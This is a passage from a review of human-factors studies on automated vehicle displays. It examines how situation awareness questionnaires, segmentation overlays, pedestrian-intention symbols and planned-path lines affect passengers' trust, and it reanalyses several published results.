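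Most studies do not measure passengers' awareness of the street separately from their awareness of the car. If awareness rises when a display is on, passengers may have learned more about the street, the car, or both. What they learn about the car probably matters more for trust, since trust is a belief about the car.

### Rating one's own awareness

The most common questionnaire is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which R. M. Taylor published in 1990 for evaluating aircraft systems. After the task, people rate ten aspects of it from 1 to 7. UC San Diego's *Situational Awareness*, a web page on such measures, notes that the SART covers workload as well as awareness. The ten ratings form three groups:

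- **Demand** (three ratings) is how unstable, complex and changeable the situation was.
- **Supply** (four ratings) is how much attention the person gave it, including how alert and focused they were and how much mental capacity they had to spare.
- **Understanding** (three ratings) is how much information they received, how good it was and how familiar the situation seemed.

Researchers add up the ratings in each group and combine the sums:

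SART score = Understanding − (Demand − Supply)

The term in brackets is the shortfall in attention. The score is lower than the person's understanding when the situation demands more attention than they supply, and higher when they have attention to spare. Scores can range from −14 to 46.

Colley and colleagues used the SART in their comparison of different amounts of spoken information. The group averages for the smallest and largest amounts were as follows:

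| | Little information | Much information |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 12.23 | 15.77 |
| Demand | 13.74 | 11.71 |
| Supply | 18.00 | 17.31 |
| **SART score** | **16.49** | **21.37** |

With little information, the total score is 12.23 − (13.74 − 18.00) = 16.49. With much information, it is 15.77 − (11.71 − 17.31) = 21.37. Higher understanding added 3.54 points to the 4.88-point difference and lower demand added 2.03, while slightly lower supply subtracted 0.69. The amount of information significantly affected the total score overall, but no two versions differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. Understanding alone differed significantly between the smallest and largest amounts of information.

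Including demand makes sense because overloaded people tend to miss things. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) found that awareness among operators of unmanned vehicles fell by about 20 percent as workload rose. But the formula subtracts demand whether or not the person missed anything. *The effects of a dual task on gaze behavior* reports that inexperienced pilots in a flight simulator scored 21.5 when they only had to fly and 18.0 when they also had a second task. Their understanding did not change significantly. Higher demand, partly offset by higher supply, accounted for about 2.8 of the 3.5 points they lost.

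Supply scores in SART are also hard to interpret for passengers. A frightened passenger who is alert and concentrating hard on the road gets a high supply score. If a display calms her enough that she starts reading, her supply score drops, and her overall SART score may drop too, even though the display has done what its designers wanted.

### More information, higher score

Colley and colleagues' more basic objection to their own result is that SART scores tend to rise with the amount of information people receive, and the experiment varied that amount. They therefore treat the higher scores as consistent with the experiment's design, not as independent evidence that passengers were more aware.

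The understanding score can rise even if a passenger learns nothing about the traffic, because one of its ratings is the quantity of information. The fullest version of the ride announced two statues along the route, and a passenger who heard about them could truthfully report receiving more information. That rating alone can rise by as much as six points, more than the 3.54 points by which the whole understanding score rose.

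Passengers may still have learned something from the announcements. Someone who cannot see the road certainly knows more after hearing that an accident is blocking the lane, but the SART cannot separate that gain from the effect of simply hearing more announcements. Research on visual displays has the same problem, because experiments with coloured overlays often use the SART, and an overlay adds information by design.

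### Questions with right answers

A test avoids this problem by checking what people know. Endsley developed the best-known one, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter freezes a simulation at moments participants cannot predict, asks them about the scene, and then compares their answers with what was happening in the simulation.

To test the passenger at the crossing, the experimenter might blank the screen and ask where the nearest pedestrian was, why the car was slowing down and what it would do in the next five seconds, one question for each of Endsley's levels. The experimenter could also ask which people the car had marked on its display. This would separately measure what the passenger knew about what the car had detected, which the SART cannot do.

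In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the experimenter asks questions while the task continues and the scene remains visible. Participants can look for an answer, so the experimenter measures how long they take as well as whether they are right. They can also put off a question until they are less busy, so the method may miss the moments when they know least.

In a meta-analysis of studies that used SAGAT or SPAM, Endsley calculated how often each test detected a difference in awareness that the researchers had expected. According to Moens and colleagues, SAGAT did so in 85.5 percent of 152 studies, and in 94 percent of the 64 studies that used it as intended, compared with 64 percent for SPAM. These percentages measure the tests' sensitivity only if the expected differences were real, and Endsley invented SAGAT. There is also little evidence on SAGAT's reliability. In one study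 of nursing students, its internal consistency ranged from 0.37 to 0.72.

Neither test is ideal for passengers. Researchers cannot freeze a real street, as *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* also points out. SPAM would work in a moving robotaxi, but asking passengers about cyclists will prompt them to look for cyclists. Even in a simulator, participants who expect questions are likely to study the street more closely than they would on an ordinary ride. In *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, Endsley reported that freezing the simulation did not disturb people's normal performance. That is reassuring for studies of pilots and other operators, who have to watch the situation anyway, but less so for studies of passengers, who might otherwise have been looking at their phones.

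### Feeling aware and being aware

The SART would be enough, without freezing the simulation, if people could judge their own awareness well. *The divergence of objective and subjective situation awareness*, Endsley's 2020 meta-analysis, compared self-ratings with SAGAT and SPAM results across many kinds of work. Moens and colleagues report that a few studies found moderate correlations between the SART and these tests, but most found no significant correlation.

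Endsley's explanation is that self-ratings of awareness reflect how confident people are and how hard they are working. People do not know what they have missed, so passengers who never saw the woman at the kerb have no reason to lower their ratings, and if the ride ends well, they may conclude that they followed what was happening well. Some of the studies found that people who rated their awareness higher were also more confident.

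A low correlation between SART and SAGAT alone does not show which measure is flawed, because a test's questions can also cover the wrong things. The evidence for SAGAT is stronger, though, since its scores also predicted performance in many studies. If a display raises passengers' SART scores, the safest interpretation is that they felt better informed. That may be enough to reassure them, but it is not enough for them to notice when the car has made a mistake.

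### Does awareness raise trust?

Petersen, Robert and colleagues (2019), in *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance*, argue that people can rely more on an automated car if it tells them what is coming. People trust an agent when they believe it can do the task. Because traffic keeps changing, they cannot be sure the car will handle the next situation, so they keep checking. They have less need to check if the car keeps them informed.

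In one experiment, 30 people used a driving simulator that represented a level 3 car on a two-lane highway. The car kept its lane and speed but could not steer around a stopped vehicle. Each participant completed three drives of about ten minutes and came across four stopped vehicles on each, two or three of them in their own lane. On one drive the car gave no messages. On another it announced "Stopped vehicle ahead". On the third it added either "No action needed" or "Take control now". The order of the drives varied.

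Meanwhile, participants searched a touchscreen for a letter Q among many Os. They earned a point for each Q they found, lost 15 points for coming too close to a stopped vehicle and lost 25 for a collision or emergency braking. The highest scorers won cash.

| | No message | Warning only | Warning and advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust score | 27.8 | 30.6 | 31.3 |
| SART understanding (average rating) | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
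| Overall awareness as published | 7.9 | 8.2 | 8.9 |
| Share of time looking at the road | 18% | 12% | 12.5% |

Trust was significantly higher with either kind of message than with none, and participants looked at the road less. Petersen and colleagues conclude that greater awareness promotes trust. However, the published awareness scores equal understanding plus supply, but the formula also requires subtracting demand. The full formula gives 5.1 without messages and 5.9 with the warning. For the warning with advice, the published supply figure of 2.2 looks like a misprint for 4.2, which would make the score 6.7. With these corrections, the order of the three drives stays the same.

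A more serious problem is that trust and awareness did not rise together. The plain warning accounted for 2.8 of the 3.5 points by which trust increased, but understanding stayed at 4.3 and overall awareness did not rise significantly. Adding the advice raised both understanding and overall awareness, but trust rose by only the remaining 0.7 points. If understanding the situation produced trust, the larger gain in trust should have come with the advice.

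The warning "Stopped vehicle ahead" describes the road, but it also shows that the car has detected the obstacle. Participants may have trusted the car more for that reason, even if they understood the road no better. Or they may simply have been relieved to have less watching to do, since they reported lower demand with the warning. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right, because it varied the messages and only measured awareness and trust as outcomes.

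Participants' behaviour is also inconclusive. They waited an average of 9.1 seconds before taking over when there were no messages, 8.0 seconds with the warning and 9.9 seconds with the advice. Petersen and colleagues count a longer wait as a sign of trust. By that measure, people trusted the car least when it gave only the warning, although they reported more trust then than on the drive without messages. They may have waited longest with the advice because they were following the instruction "Take control now", which came about nine seconds after the stopped vehicle appeared.

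These participants were also in a very different position from robotaxi passengers. They had to take over, and doing so too late lost them points and could lose them a cash bonus, so a message that told them when to act was useful in a way it would not be to a passenger, who never has to take over. Searching for the letter Q kept their eyes off the road, while a passenger can look out of the window at any time. They knew that the car could not handle a stopped vehicle by itself, so some of the trust they developed may have been in its warnings rather than its driving. Petersen and colleagues add that the participants were young, with an average age of 25.7, and had little experience with driver assistance. Four in five had never used adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead.

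Trust can also rise without any gain in tested awareness, so a researcher cannot infer greater awareness from greater trust. *Happiness and high reliability develop affective trust in in-vehicle agents* compared happy, angry and neutral participants who rode with a talking assistant. Happiness increased affective trust, the part of trust that rests on feeling. On SAGAT, however, happy participants scored 70 percent on questions about what was around them and 40 percent on questions about what it meant, while neutral participants scored 88 and 65 percent. A more reliable assistant also increased trust but made no significant difference to awareness. The experiment did not vary information about the road, so it does not show whether such information can raise trust.

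### When awareness should lower trust

Awareness should raise passengers' trust only if what they notice suggests that the car is reliable. Suppose a passenger sees a cyclist at dusk and notices that the display, which has marked every other cyclist so far, does not mark this one. She now knows more about the road and the car than a passenger who was reading, and she has good reason to trust the car less.

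An example with invented numbers shows that a passenger can learn much more about a car from a cyclist its display omits than from one it marks correctly. Suppose a good car marks 95 percent of cyclists and a poor one marks 70 percent, and the passenger at first thinks she is equally likely to be in either. The good car omits 5 percent of cyclists and the poor car omits 30 percent, so after one omission the odds are six to one that she is in the poor car. Because both cars mark most cyclists, the display would have to mark the next six correctly to bring the odds back to about even.

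A sighted participant in the study by Colley and colleagues said that sounds announcing turns and pedestrians made them more anxious, because if they could see a pedestrian and no sound came promptly, the car might not have detected the pedestrian. A car that never announced pedestrians would not have raised this doubt. The doubt could also be mistaken, because the signals in the study came only two seconds before the car acted. A passenger who saw a pedestrian earlier than that would have heard nothing, even if the car had already detected the pedestrian.

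## Showing what the car has detected

A display can mark every road user for as long as the software recognises them, instead of announcing a pedestrian two seconds before the car acts. Passengers can then check what the software has detected without knowing how it works, simply by comparing the coloured figures on the display with the people they can see.

*Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load* (Colley, Eder and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea with coloured semantic segmentation. Colley and colleagues argue that such an overlay needs no separate symbol for uncertainty, because its colours flicker, vanish or change when the software's classification is uncertain, and the passenger can see which object is causing the problem. They therefore hoped to calibrate trust, not just raise it. They ran one study with faultless colouring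 and another with the output of real software, and only the faultless version appeared to raise trust.

### Early designs

For *Supporting Trust in Autonomous Driving* (2017), Haeuslschmid, von Buelow and colleagues seated 30 people in a Volkswagen in a garage and projected videos of city driving onto the wall in front of it. On one ride, a simulated head-up display showed a miniature world, an animated model of the road with nearby cars, traffic lights and warnings. On another, a cartoon chauffeur looked towards the same objects and events. On the baseline ride, participants saw only the car's turn signals.

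After each seven-minute ride, trust averaged 2.9 out of 4 with the miniature world, 2.7 with the chauffeur and 2.4 with the turn signals, but these differences were not significant. Once participants had seen all three displays and rated them side by side, every difference was significant and the miniature world was rated highest. It also scored significantly higher than the turn signals on perceived safety, even in the ratings straight after each ride. The chauffeur may have done worse because passengers cannot tell from its glance to the left whether the car has detected the cyclist, the parked van or both. Haeuslschmid and colleagues suspect that the miniature world simply looked more competent.

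Lindemann, Lee and Rigoll (2018), in *Catch My Drift*, showed far more on the windshield. Their 32 participants each took four automated rides of about three minutes through a virtual city in a simulator with stereoscopic projection. On these rides, a child might run out from behind a parked car. The display outlined possible hazards in yellow and immediate ones in red. It also showed arrows for oncoming traffic, where the car would stop after hard braking, road signs and reasons for driving slowly. Two rides had the full display, and two had only basic trip information. Fog limited the view to about 50 metres on one ride of each kind.

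| | Clear, basic display | Clear, full display | Fog, basic display | Fog, full display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about the scene | 50% | 70% | 39% | 65% |
| Felt safe (1 to 7) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Trusted the system (1 to 7) | 4.6 | 5.5 | 4.1 | 5.4 |

The awareness scores come from a test modelled on SAGAT, not from self-ratings, but some questions, such as why the car had just slowed down, gave the display an advantage. The experiment also can't show how much the coloured outlines contributed, because participants saw them together with planned manoeuvres and explanations.

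Lindemann and colleagues also asked participants to rate their own awareness. On rides with the basic display, these ratings correlated weakly with the test scores (0.38). With the full display, the correlation was not significant, so participants who felt better informed did not reliably score higher.

In an experiment by Wintersberger and colleagues, which Lindemann and colleagues describe, an automated car overtook others on a straight country road. Colour-coded markers on the other cars increased trust and acceptance. In 2019 the same group published work on marking vehicles in poor visibility. In fog, a marker shows passengers that the car can detect something they cannot see, which is a good reason to trust the car. But they cannot check the marker until the other vehicle appears. This may limit the marker's effect on trust, since Woide and colleagues (2022) found, according to Jansen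 and colleagues, that a bird's-eye view of detected vehicles builds trust only when people can check it against the road.

### A simulated city with faultless colouring

In Colley and colleagues' first study, 32 people with an average age of 27 each watched five online videos of the same ride, which lasted about 50 seconds. The car drove through a lively virtual city, where pedestrians used the crosswalks and one pedestrian and one cyclist crossed elsewhere. One version had no display. Two versions coloured only moving road users (vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists), and the other two also coloured signposts. In each pair, one version showed the colours in an overlay and the other on a tablet in the middle of the dashboard. Because the researchers controlled the virtual city, they could colour every object perfectly.

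On the questionnaire by Jian and colleagues, trust averaged 4.29 without a display, 4.59 and 4.65 with the two tablet versions, and 5.17 with the overlay that included signposts. Trust was significantly higher with this overlay than with either tablet version, but the difference between this overlay and no display was not quite significant (adjusted *p* = 0.051).

The full overlay probably did raise trust in this video, even though the difference narrowly missed significance. Five versions make ten pairs, so the researchers multiplied each *p* value by ten to correct for the number of tests. The uncorrected value must have been about 0.005, which would have been clearly significant in a study that compared only these two versions. The difference is also about two thirds of a standard deviation, which is more than a medium effect by the usual convention.

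Self-rated situation awareness also rose, from a SART score of 16.25 without a display to 19.56 with the full overlay. One participant wrote that without the display they had been "alert at every encounter" and had hoped the car would not crash.

The car drove the same way in every version, but participants thought it recognised signposts significantly worse when the overlay coloured only moving road users than when it also coloured signposts. They apparently assumed that the car had not detected the objects it left unmarked. Leaving signs uncoloured to keep the view tidy may therefore make the car seem less capable than it is. Ratings of its steering and speed control did not differ significantly.

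### Overlay or tablet

The tablet versions also required more mental effort. Mental load averaged 7.4 when the tablet showed moving road users and 5.7 with the full overlay, though the researchers did not find a significant difference between the overlay and no display. Adding signposts raised the overlay's usability score from 74 to 78 out of 100 but lowered the tablet's from 64 to 63. Colley and colleagues suggest that passengers have to match each additional object on a tablet with the street, which may explain the extra effort.

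In other experiments, graphics attached to the scene mostly did better. *Effect of Visualization of Pedestrian Intention Recognition on Trust and Cognitive Load* (Colley, Bräuner and colleagues) earlier compared an overlay with a tablet in virtual reality, and participants rated the overlay better for mental load. *Trust and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Peillard and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of showing how soon the car would reach an object. Trust and perceived safety were significantly higher, and people found objects easier to detect, when the graphic was fixed to a place in the scene rather than on the screen.

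The results were less clear in an experiment on critical situations, in which 20 people in virtual reality tried displays based on overlays, a head-up display or light bands (Colley, 2021). All of them increased trust and perceived safety compared with no display, but there were hardly any significant differences among them. Twenty people are too few to rule out moderate differences, but adding a display may have a larger effect than slightly improving a good one.

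The online study may also have put the tablet at a disadvantage. On a home monitor, the simulated tablet fills only part of the picture, and viewers cannot lean towards it as robotaxi passengers can with a real screen. The same video puts an overlay at little disadvantage, because the researchers can align it perfectly with the street. On a real windshield, the overlay has to adjust as the passenger's head moves to stay aligned.

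### Real streets and real software

For their second study, Colley and colleagues replaced the virtual city with film of a ride through the busy centre of Ulm, in southern Germany, shot from the passenger seat of a car. They ran the film through Panoptic-DeepLab, a segmentation model that was among the most accurate of its time. The model still made mistakes, and the colours flickered. The researchers deliberately kept the flicker to show participants how uncertain the recognition was.

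Forty-one new participants watched the 3-minute, 37-second video twice, once without a display and once with the full overlay, in random order.

| | No display | Full overlay |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation (32 people): trust | 4.29 | 5.17 |
| Simulation: SART | 16.25 | 19.56 |
| Real footage (41 people): trust | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Real footage: SART | 16.61 | 21.02 |

With the real footage, the SART score rose by 4.4 points, more than in the simulation. Trust, mental load and usability did not change significantly. The trust averages should be compared only within each study. Colley and colleagues name the same questionnaire for both studies, but the spread of answers was about half as large with the real footage, which suggests that the questionnaire may have been scored on a shorter scale there.

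The small sample probably doesn't explain the missing effect. Even if each person's two trust ratings had been unrelated, 41 people would be enough to estimate the average change to within about a third of a point, or 0.45 standard deviations. The rise in the simulation was about two thirds of a standard deviation, so a rise that large falls outside this range, but trust may still have increased slightly.

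With the realistic display, then, higher self-rated awareness on the SART did not come with higher trust. This counts against the second step of the argument for showing more, that better understanding raises trust, but does not refute it, because SART scores tend to rise with the amount of information shown and nobody tested what these participants knew about the street. Still, designers cannot assume that a higher SART score means higher trust.

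### Why trust stayed where it was

Flicker is a likely cause. One participant said the overlay "made me realize, how bad the recognition still works" and that they had trusted the car more without it. Another asked for outlines instead of filled shapes and for as little flickering as possible. In a dissertation on people's first contact with fully automated driving, which includes studies in real vehicles on the road, Gauer similarly concluded that errors in a display can make trust stagnate.

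However, participants in the Ulm study rated the car's recognition significantly better with the imperfect overlay than without one. If the flicker had convinced most of them that the car detected things poorly, those ratings should have fallen. Without a display, they could judge only from the car's driving, so even a shaky overlay may have been their best evidence that the car noticed pedestrians at all. The overlay showed them both that the software worked and that it made mistakes, and these two impressions may have cancelled each other out, whereas in the simulation there were no mistakes to offset the good impression.

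The Ulm footage was also busier, with more pedestrians and a parked vehicle that pulled out into traffic, so the overlay showed more coloured shapes. This clutter could have been unpleasant enough to offset the benefit of the information, but the questionnaire results give little support for that explanation. Participants rated the situation as equally demanding with and without the overlay, and the small rise in mental load, from 8.05 to 8.85, was not significant.

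Differences between the participants could also matter. The people who watched the Ulm video reported a low general readiness to trust, and Colley and colleagues give no comparable figure for the simulation group. But each person rated the ride both with and without the overlay. A distrustful group would explain low average trust more easily than it would explain why the overlay didn't change that trust, unless distrustful people are especially quick to notice errors.

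The studies also differed in less obvious ways. In the simulation, participants saw five versions, including two tablets that most of them liked less, and the overlay may have looked better by comparison. The Ulm participants had no tablet to compare it with. Their video was also about four times as long, which gave them more time to notice faults. The researchers had told participants to follow the detections closely and assess them. A passenger using a phone would probably notice fewer faults, but would also take in less of the useful information.

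The two studies differ in too many ways to establish that the software's errors kept trust from rising. An experiment could test that directly by colouring the same street footage twice, once with a real model and once by hand without errors. Haeuslschmid and colleagues tested only a display without recognition errors, a miniature world drawn by hand to match real city videos. Trust rose in the direct comparison but not significantly after the individual rides. An error-free display therefore seems able to raise trust somewhat with real footage, though the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence from the simulation.

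### What an unchanged average can hide

Average trust also stays the same when some people's gains offset other people's losses. The loss of trust by the participant who saw the faulty recognition must have been offset by gains among one or more others. In their garage study, Haeuslschmid and colleagues also found that some participants felt safer when a display showed that the car clearly understood the situation, while others felt safer with no display.

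In the Ulm study, the standard deviation of trust was 0.76 without the overlay and 0.75 with it. If half the participants had gained half a point and the other half had lost half a point, regardless of their initial trust, the standard deviation would have risen to about 0.91. By this rough check, large opposite changes are plausible only if trusting people tended to lose trust and sceptical people tended to gain it.

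A display that corrects people's first impressions should produce that pattern, but so would random error, because someone who happens to give an unusually high answer the first time will usually give a lower one the next. The averages don't show which explanation is right. To find out, researchers would have to publish how much each person's answers changed and check whether people who noticed more errors lost more trust.

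### Detection displays since 2021

Later studies have mostly tested more kinds of display, and they do not settle whether accurate colouring itself raises trust. *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning*, a larger online study by Colley, Rädler and Glimmann with 216 people and real footage, compared displays of detection with displays of prediction and planned path. When participants disliked a display, they also thought less of the car's abilities. This fits the finding about uncoloured signposts, where people also judged the car by what it displayed.

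Tran and colleagues compared no highlighting with five ways of highlighting objects in five traffic scenes: boxes, spotlights, arrows, a zoomed view and semantic segmentation. No method was best in every scene, but boxes and spotlights were more effective when an object was partly hidden or the scene was ambiguous. For the woman behind the van, a box may therefore work better than a tint, which can cover only the part of her that is visible. The 2021 studies fully coloured every object, and their results may not hold for other forms of detection display.

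The three-day study by Jansen and colleagues used an overlay modelled on the one from 2021, again with real software and the errors it made. Participants had mixed reactions to the inconsistent detection of pedestrians, much as they had to the Ulm video, but trust still rose over the three days. The study had no rides without the overlay for comparison, so this rise does not contradict the 2021 finding that the overlay did not raise trust.

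In *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations*, Colley, Jansen and colleagues (2026) treated colouring as something to adjust for each passenger. In their online simulation with 74 people, segmentation could be turned on or off and made more or less transparent. It was one of several elements that together had 16 settings. In some groups, software proposed new combinations based on each participant's ratings. Because several elements changed at once, the results cannot isolate the effect of colouring on trust. According to preliminary data, which are incomplete for some participants, the final designs still differed substantially from person to person on the third day.

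## Showing what the car expects and where it will go

A tint over a pedestrian at the kerb shows that the car has detected her, but not whether it expects her to step out or is about to brake. Displays of predictions and planned paths show this, so they should help passengers most with anticipation. They are also riskier for the designer, because a passenger can compare a prediction with what happens a few seconds later and will notice when it was wrong.

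### Icons for people, lines for vehicles

The car mainly needs to predict whether a pedestrian will cross, so a symbol in two or three colours is enough to show the prediction. Another vehicle may drive straight on, turn, make a U-turn or stop, so Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023) argue in *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles* for drawing its expected path on the road. Designers usually draw the car's own planned path in the same style, as a line or a row of arrows starting just in front of the car.

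A predicted path becomes less certain the further ahead it reaches. A display that draws the path as a line can show this by changing the line's colour, fading it, or widening it into a cone that covers more possible positions. In Colley and colleagues' simulation, every coloured line ran from blue at the near end, where the software is most certain, to red at the far end, even on a clear road. Passengers could learn from the colours that predictions become less certain further ahead, but not whether a particular prediction was doubtful. Passengers who had not been told what the colours meant might also mistake the red end for a warning.

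### Circles over pedestrians' heads

In 2020, Colley and colleagues tested intention symbols on 15 people, most of them students, in virtual reality. Each participant took five rides of five minutes through a city where pedestrians stood in groups and sometimes crossed outside the crosswalks. One ride had no display. On two others, an overlay placed a coloured circle over each pedestrian's head, and on the last two, a tablet showed the circles on a drawing of the street.

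The circles also differed in how much they showed. The simpler version showed only whether the software had worked out what the pedestrian intended to do, with purple for yes and yellow for no. In the fuller version, dark blue meant that the pedestrian would cross, light blue meant that they would stay on the pavement, and yellow meant that their intention was unclear.

Trust on the questionnaire by Jian and colleagues averaged 3.86 out of 7 without a display and 5.33 with the fuller overlay. This difference is large, at more than 0.9 standard deviations, but 15 people are too few to estimate its size precisely. The fuller circles produced more trust than the simpler ones, and the overlay produced more than the tablet. When participants ranked the five rides, the tablet with the simpler circles came last, just behind no display. One participant called these circles useless because they did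 not show what the pedestrians wanted to do. Passengers apparently gain little from knowing that the car has formed an expectation if they cannot see what it is.

Colley and colleagues also asked participants how far ahead the car could recognise pedestrians. The simulated car detected them up to 35 metres away. Converted into metres, participants' estimates averaged about 24 without a display and 33 with the simpler tablet version, a significant difference. Estimates of how far ahead the car recognised pedestrians' intentions rose from about 18 to 24 metres, closer to the true figure of 30, but that change was not significant. The display made people's beliefs about detection range more accurate as well as more favourable.

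These symbols never showed a wrong prediction, though in rare cases a circle showed that the software was unsure. The researchers had scripted the pedestrians' movements and so knew what each of them would do, an advantage no real car has.

### One street, eight versions

Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations*, replaced the scripted pedestrians with real ones. They filmed a ride through the busy centre of Ulm and showed it online to 216 people in the United States. The researchers showed or hid the colour tint for detection, the predictions and the planned path separately, which gave eight versions of the display. Each participant saw only one version, so each group had about 27 people, but the researchers could compare everyone who saw the planned path, roughly 108 people, with everyone who did not.

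A neural network now estimated whether each pedestrian would cross, and some of its estimates were wrong. The display showed them as circles in the same three colours as before. For other vehicles, it showed rows of arrows that ran from blue, where the prediction was certain, to pink, where it was less certain. No software could predict vehicle paths from video alone, so Colley and colleagues drew these arrows by hand in a video editor. They also drew the car's own path by hand.

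Participants who saw the car's planned path trusted it less than those who did not, averaging 3.11 out of 5 compared with 3.54 on Körber's two trust items. The difference is about 0.43 standard deviations, in the opposite direction to what designers hope for. Seeing the path also lowered participants' belief that the car recognised signposts and predicted the movements of pedestrians and vehicles. It did not make the car's next action significantly clearer, even though the path is meant to show it.

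The predictions did not significantly change trust, but they made almost everything else worse:

| | Predictions hidden | Predictions shown |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload (1 to 20) | 9.89 | 12.40 |
| Too many visualisations (1 to 7) | 2.53 | 4.16 |
| Car recognises all pedestrians (1 to 7) | 5.65 | 4.51 |
| Car recognises all vehicles (1 to 7) | 5.73 | 5.02 |
| Car steers perfectly (1 to 7) | 5.99 | 5.64 |
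| I would have driven better (1 to 7) | 3.75 | 4.28 |

The car steered identically in all eight versions, so the display must have caused the lower rating for steering. Colley and colleagues suggest that the circles led viewers to compare their own guess about each pedestrian with the software's prediction. That comparison takes effort and reveals the software's mistakes, which may have lowered viewers' opinion of the car as a whole. The explanation is plausible, but the predictions always included both circles and arrows, so the experiment can't show which of them lowered the rating.

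Perceived safety followed a more complicated pattern, in which the effect of each type of information depended on the other two (a three-way interaction). When the display already showed predictions, adding the detection tint raised perceived safety if the planned path was visible but lowered it if the path was hidden. Adding the tint also lowered perceived safety when the display showed the path without predictions.

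Perceived safety was highest among people who saw no display or only the detection tint, so showing what the car had detected, what it expected and what it would do was no improvement on showing nothing. No two of the eight groups differed significantly from each other. The results therefore don't establish that passengers want all three kinds of information. The pattern is intricate and comes from groups of 27, so it needs repeating before anyone designs a display around it.

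Colley and colleagues read the low ratings as a sign that people trust such cars too much until they see how the software performs. They may be right, but the experiment did not measure how well the car actually performed, so it cannot show that the lower trust was more accurate.

### A coloured line and a real planner

A 2023 paper by Colley and colleagues reports two online studies. In one, a simulation, 280 people each watched one two-minute ride through a virtual city. One group saw no display. The other twelve groups saw the car's planned path and other vehicles' predicted paths, with a different combination of shape (a line, a double line marking the vehicle's edges, or a cone), colour and fading for each group. None of the twelve displays significantly changed trust, perceived safety or mental workload.

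This is weak evidence that such displays have no effect. With about 22 people in each group, a comparison of two groups would detect a true medium-sized effect only about a third of the time. Workload also could not have fallen much, since it averaged less than 4 out of 20 in every group.

The simulation was more useful for choosing a design. Participants rated their understanding highest with the single line and lower when the paths faded out, and one found the double lines "easily mistakable for headlights". Colour had no clear advantage in these results, but Colley and colleagues chose a coloured line partly because earlier research had favoured colour for showing uncertainty.

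For the other study, Colley and colleagues filmed a calmer town with a test vehicle that carried cameras, radar and lidar. A neural network predicted where other vehicles would be over the next three seconds, or about 42 metres of travel at 50 kilometres per hour. It produced six possible paths for each vehicle, and the display showed only the most probable. A person drove during the filming, and planning software calculated the car's own path afterwards, so the path on the display could differ from the one the car took in the video. The researchers consider the deviation minor, and no participant mentioned it.

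Each of the 238 participants watched nearly seven minutes of this footage in one of four versions: with both kinds of path, only the car's own, only those of other vehicles, or neither. Trust averaged 3.71 with the car's planned path and 3.41 without it. This is a small effect, with the path explaining about 3 percent of the variation in trust that the other parts of the design did not account for (partial eta squared = 0.03). With the planned path, participants also found it slightly clearer what the car would do next (5.10 against 4.90 out of 7). One participant who saw no paths wrote that they had worried throughout about not knowing where the car was going. Another participant said that the colours on the planned path made them doubt whether the car could drive.

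The published test of the trust result lists 152 degrees of freedom, but with 238 people in four groups there should be 234. Recalculating from the averages and standard deviations gives a *p* value of about 0.02, so the difference is still significant.

The claim about perceived safety is weaker. Colley and colleagues write in the abstract and discussion that showing other vehicles' predicted paths improved perceived safety, but they report no significant difference in the results section. The test across the four groups narrowly missed significance (*p* ≈ 0.053). The more specific result that came close to significance was for the car's own planned path, not the paths of other vehicles.

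### Why the planned path lowered trust once and raised it once

The two studies with real footage used the same two trust items on the same scale:

| | Without planned path | With planned path | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, busy city centre | 3.54 | 3.11 | −0.43 |
| 2023, calm town | 3.41 | 3.71 | +0.30 |

The disagreement is unlikely to be due to chance. The two effects differ by 0.73 points, about four times the standard error of that difference. If the planned path had the same true effect in both studies, a gap this wide would arise in fewer than one in a thousand pairs of studies. Both papers test many outcomes, which makes a stray result somewhat more likely than that, but probably not enough to explain a reversal. Trust without the path was similar in the two studies, so the disagreement comes mainly from the people who saw it.

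The 2022 participants averaged 26 years old and about three quarters were women, while the 2023 participants averaged 36 and about half were women. Both studies recruited people from the United States through the same website, and both groups reported similar interest in automated vehicles. Each study assigned participants to its versions at random, so a younger or more sceptical sample would lower trust both with and without the planned path. The difference between the samples could reverse the path's effect only if young women disliked planned paths that older and male viewers liked, and nothing in either study suggests this.

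Software quality does not seem to explain the difference, even though the later study used a real planner. In 2022 the researchers drew the path by hand on a finished film, so it contained no planner errors. The sensors probably improved how well the graphics fit the road. With lidar and calibrated cameras, a computer can lay a line precisely on the road surface, while arrows placed by eye on a moving video may slide or float.

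The scene could matter more, because in the busy centre of Ulm a passenger has to search for the reason the path changes. Participants in the 2022 study who saw the planned path without the detection tint found the reasons for the car's behaviour less clear than those who saw neither. When the tint was also shown, the path made the reasons clearer. In a quiet town with roundabouts, there are fewer people to search among, and a passenger can see from the road why the line bends round the next exit.

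There is also evidence that the way the paths were drawn lowered the ratings. In 2022, the predictions and the planned path, which both used arrows, lowered ratings of trust or of the car's abilities, while the detection tint lowered neither. In 2023, when Colley and colleagues drew both kinds of path as continuous lines, the planned path raised trust and the predicted paths raised ratings of the car's steering and speed control. Because both displays lowered ratings in one study and raised them in the other, a feature they shared is a more likely cause than anything specific to the planned path. Clutter is a poor explanation for the loss of trust, because the planned path did not significantly increase clutter or workload in 2022.

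The studies also differed in what participants knew beforehand. In 2023, Colley and colleagues told them that the line showed the car's planned path, with blue meaning high certainty and red low certainty. The introduction that Colley and colleagues quote from the 2022 study mentions that the car tries to predict what pedestrians and other cars will do, but does not explain the symbols. Having to guess what the blue and pink arrows meant could easily have unsettled viewers, and would also explain why the arrows did not make the car's next action clearer.

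The drawing and the missing explanation therefore seem the most likely causes, though the busy street may also have contributed. The two studies changed all three at once, so their results cannot separate the effects.

### Paths in combination with other information

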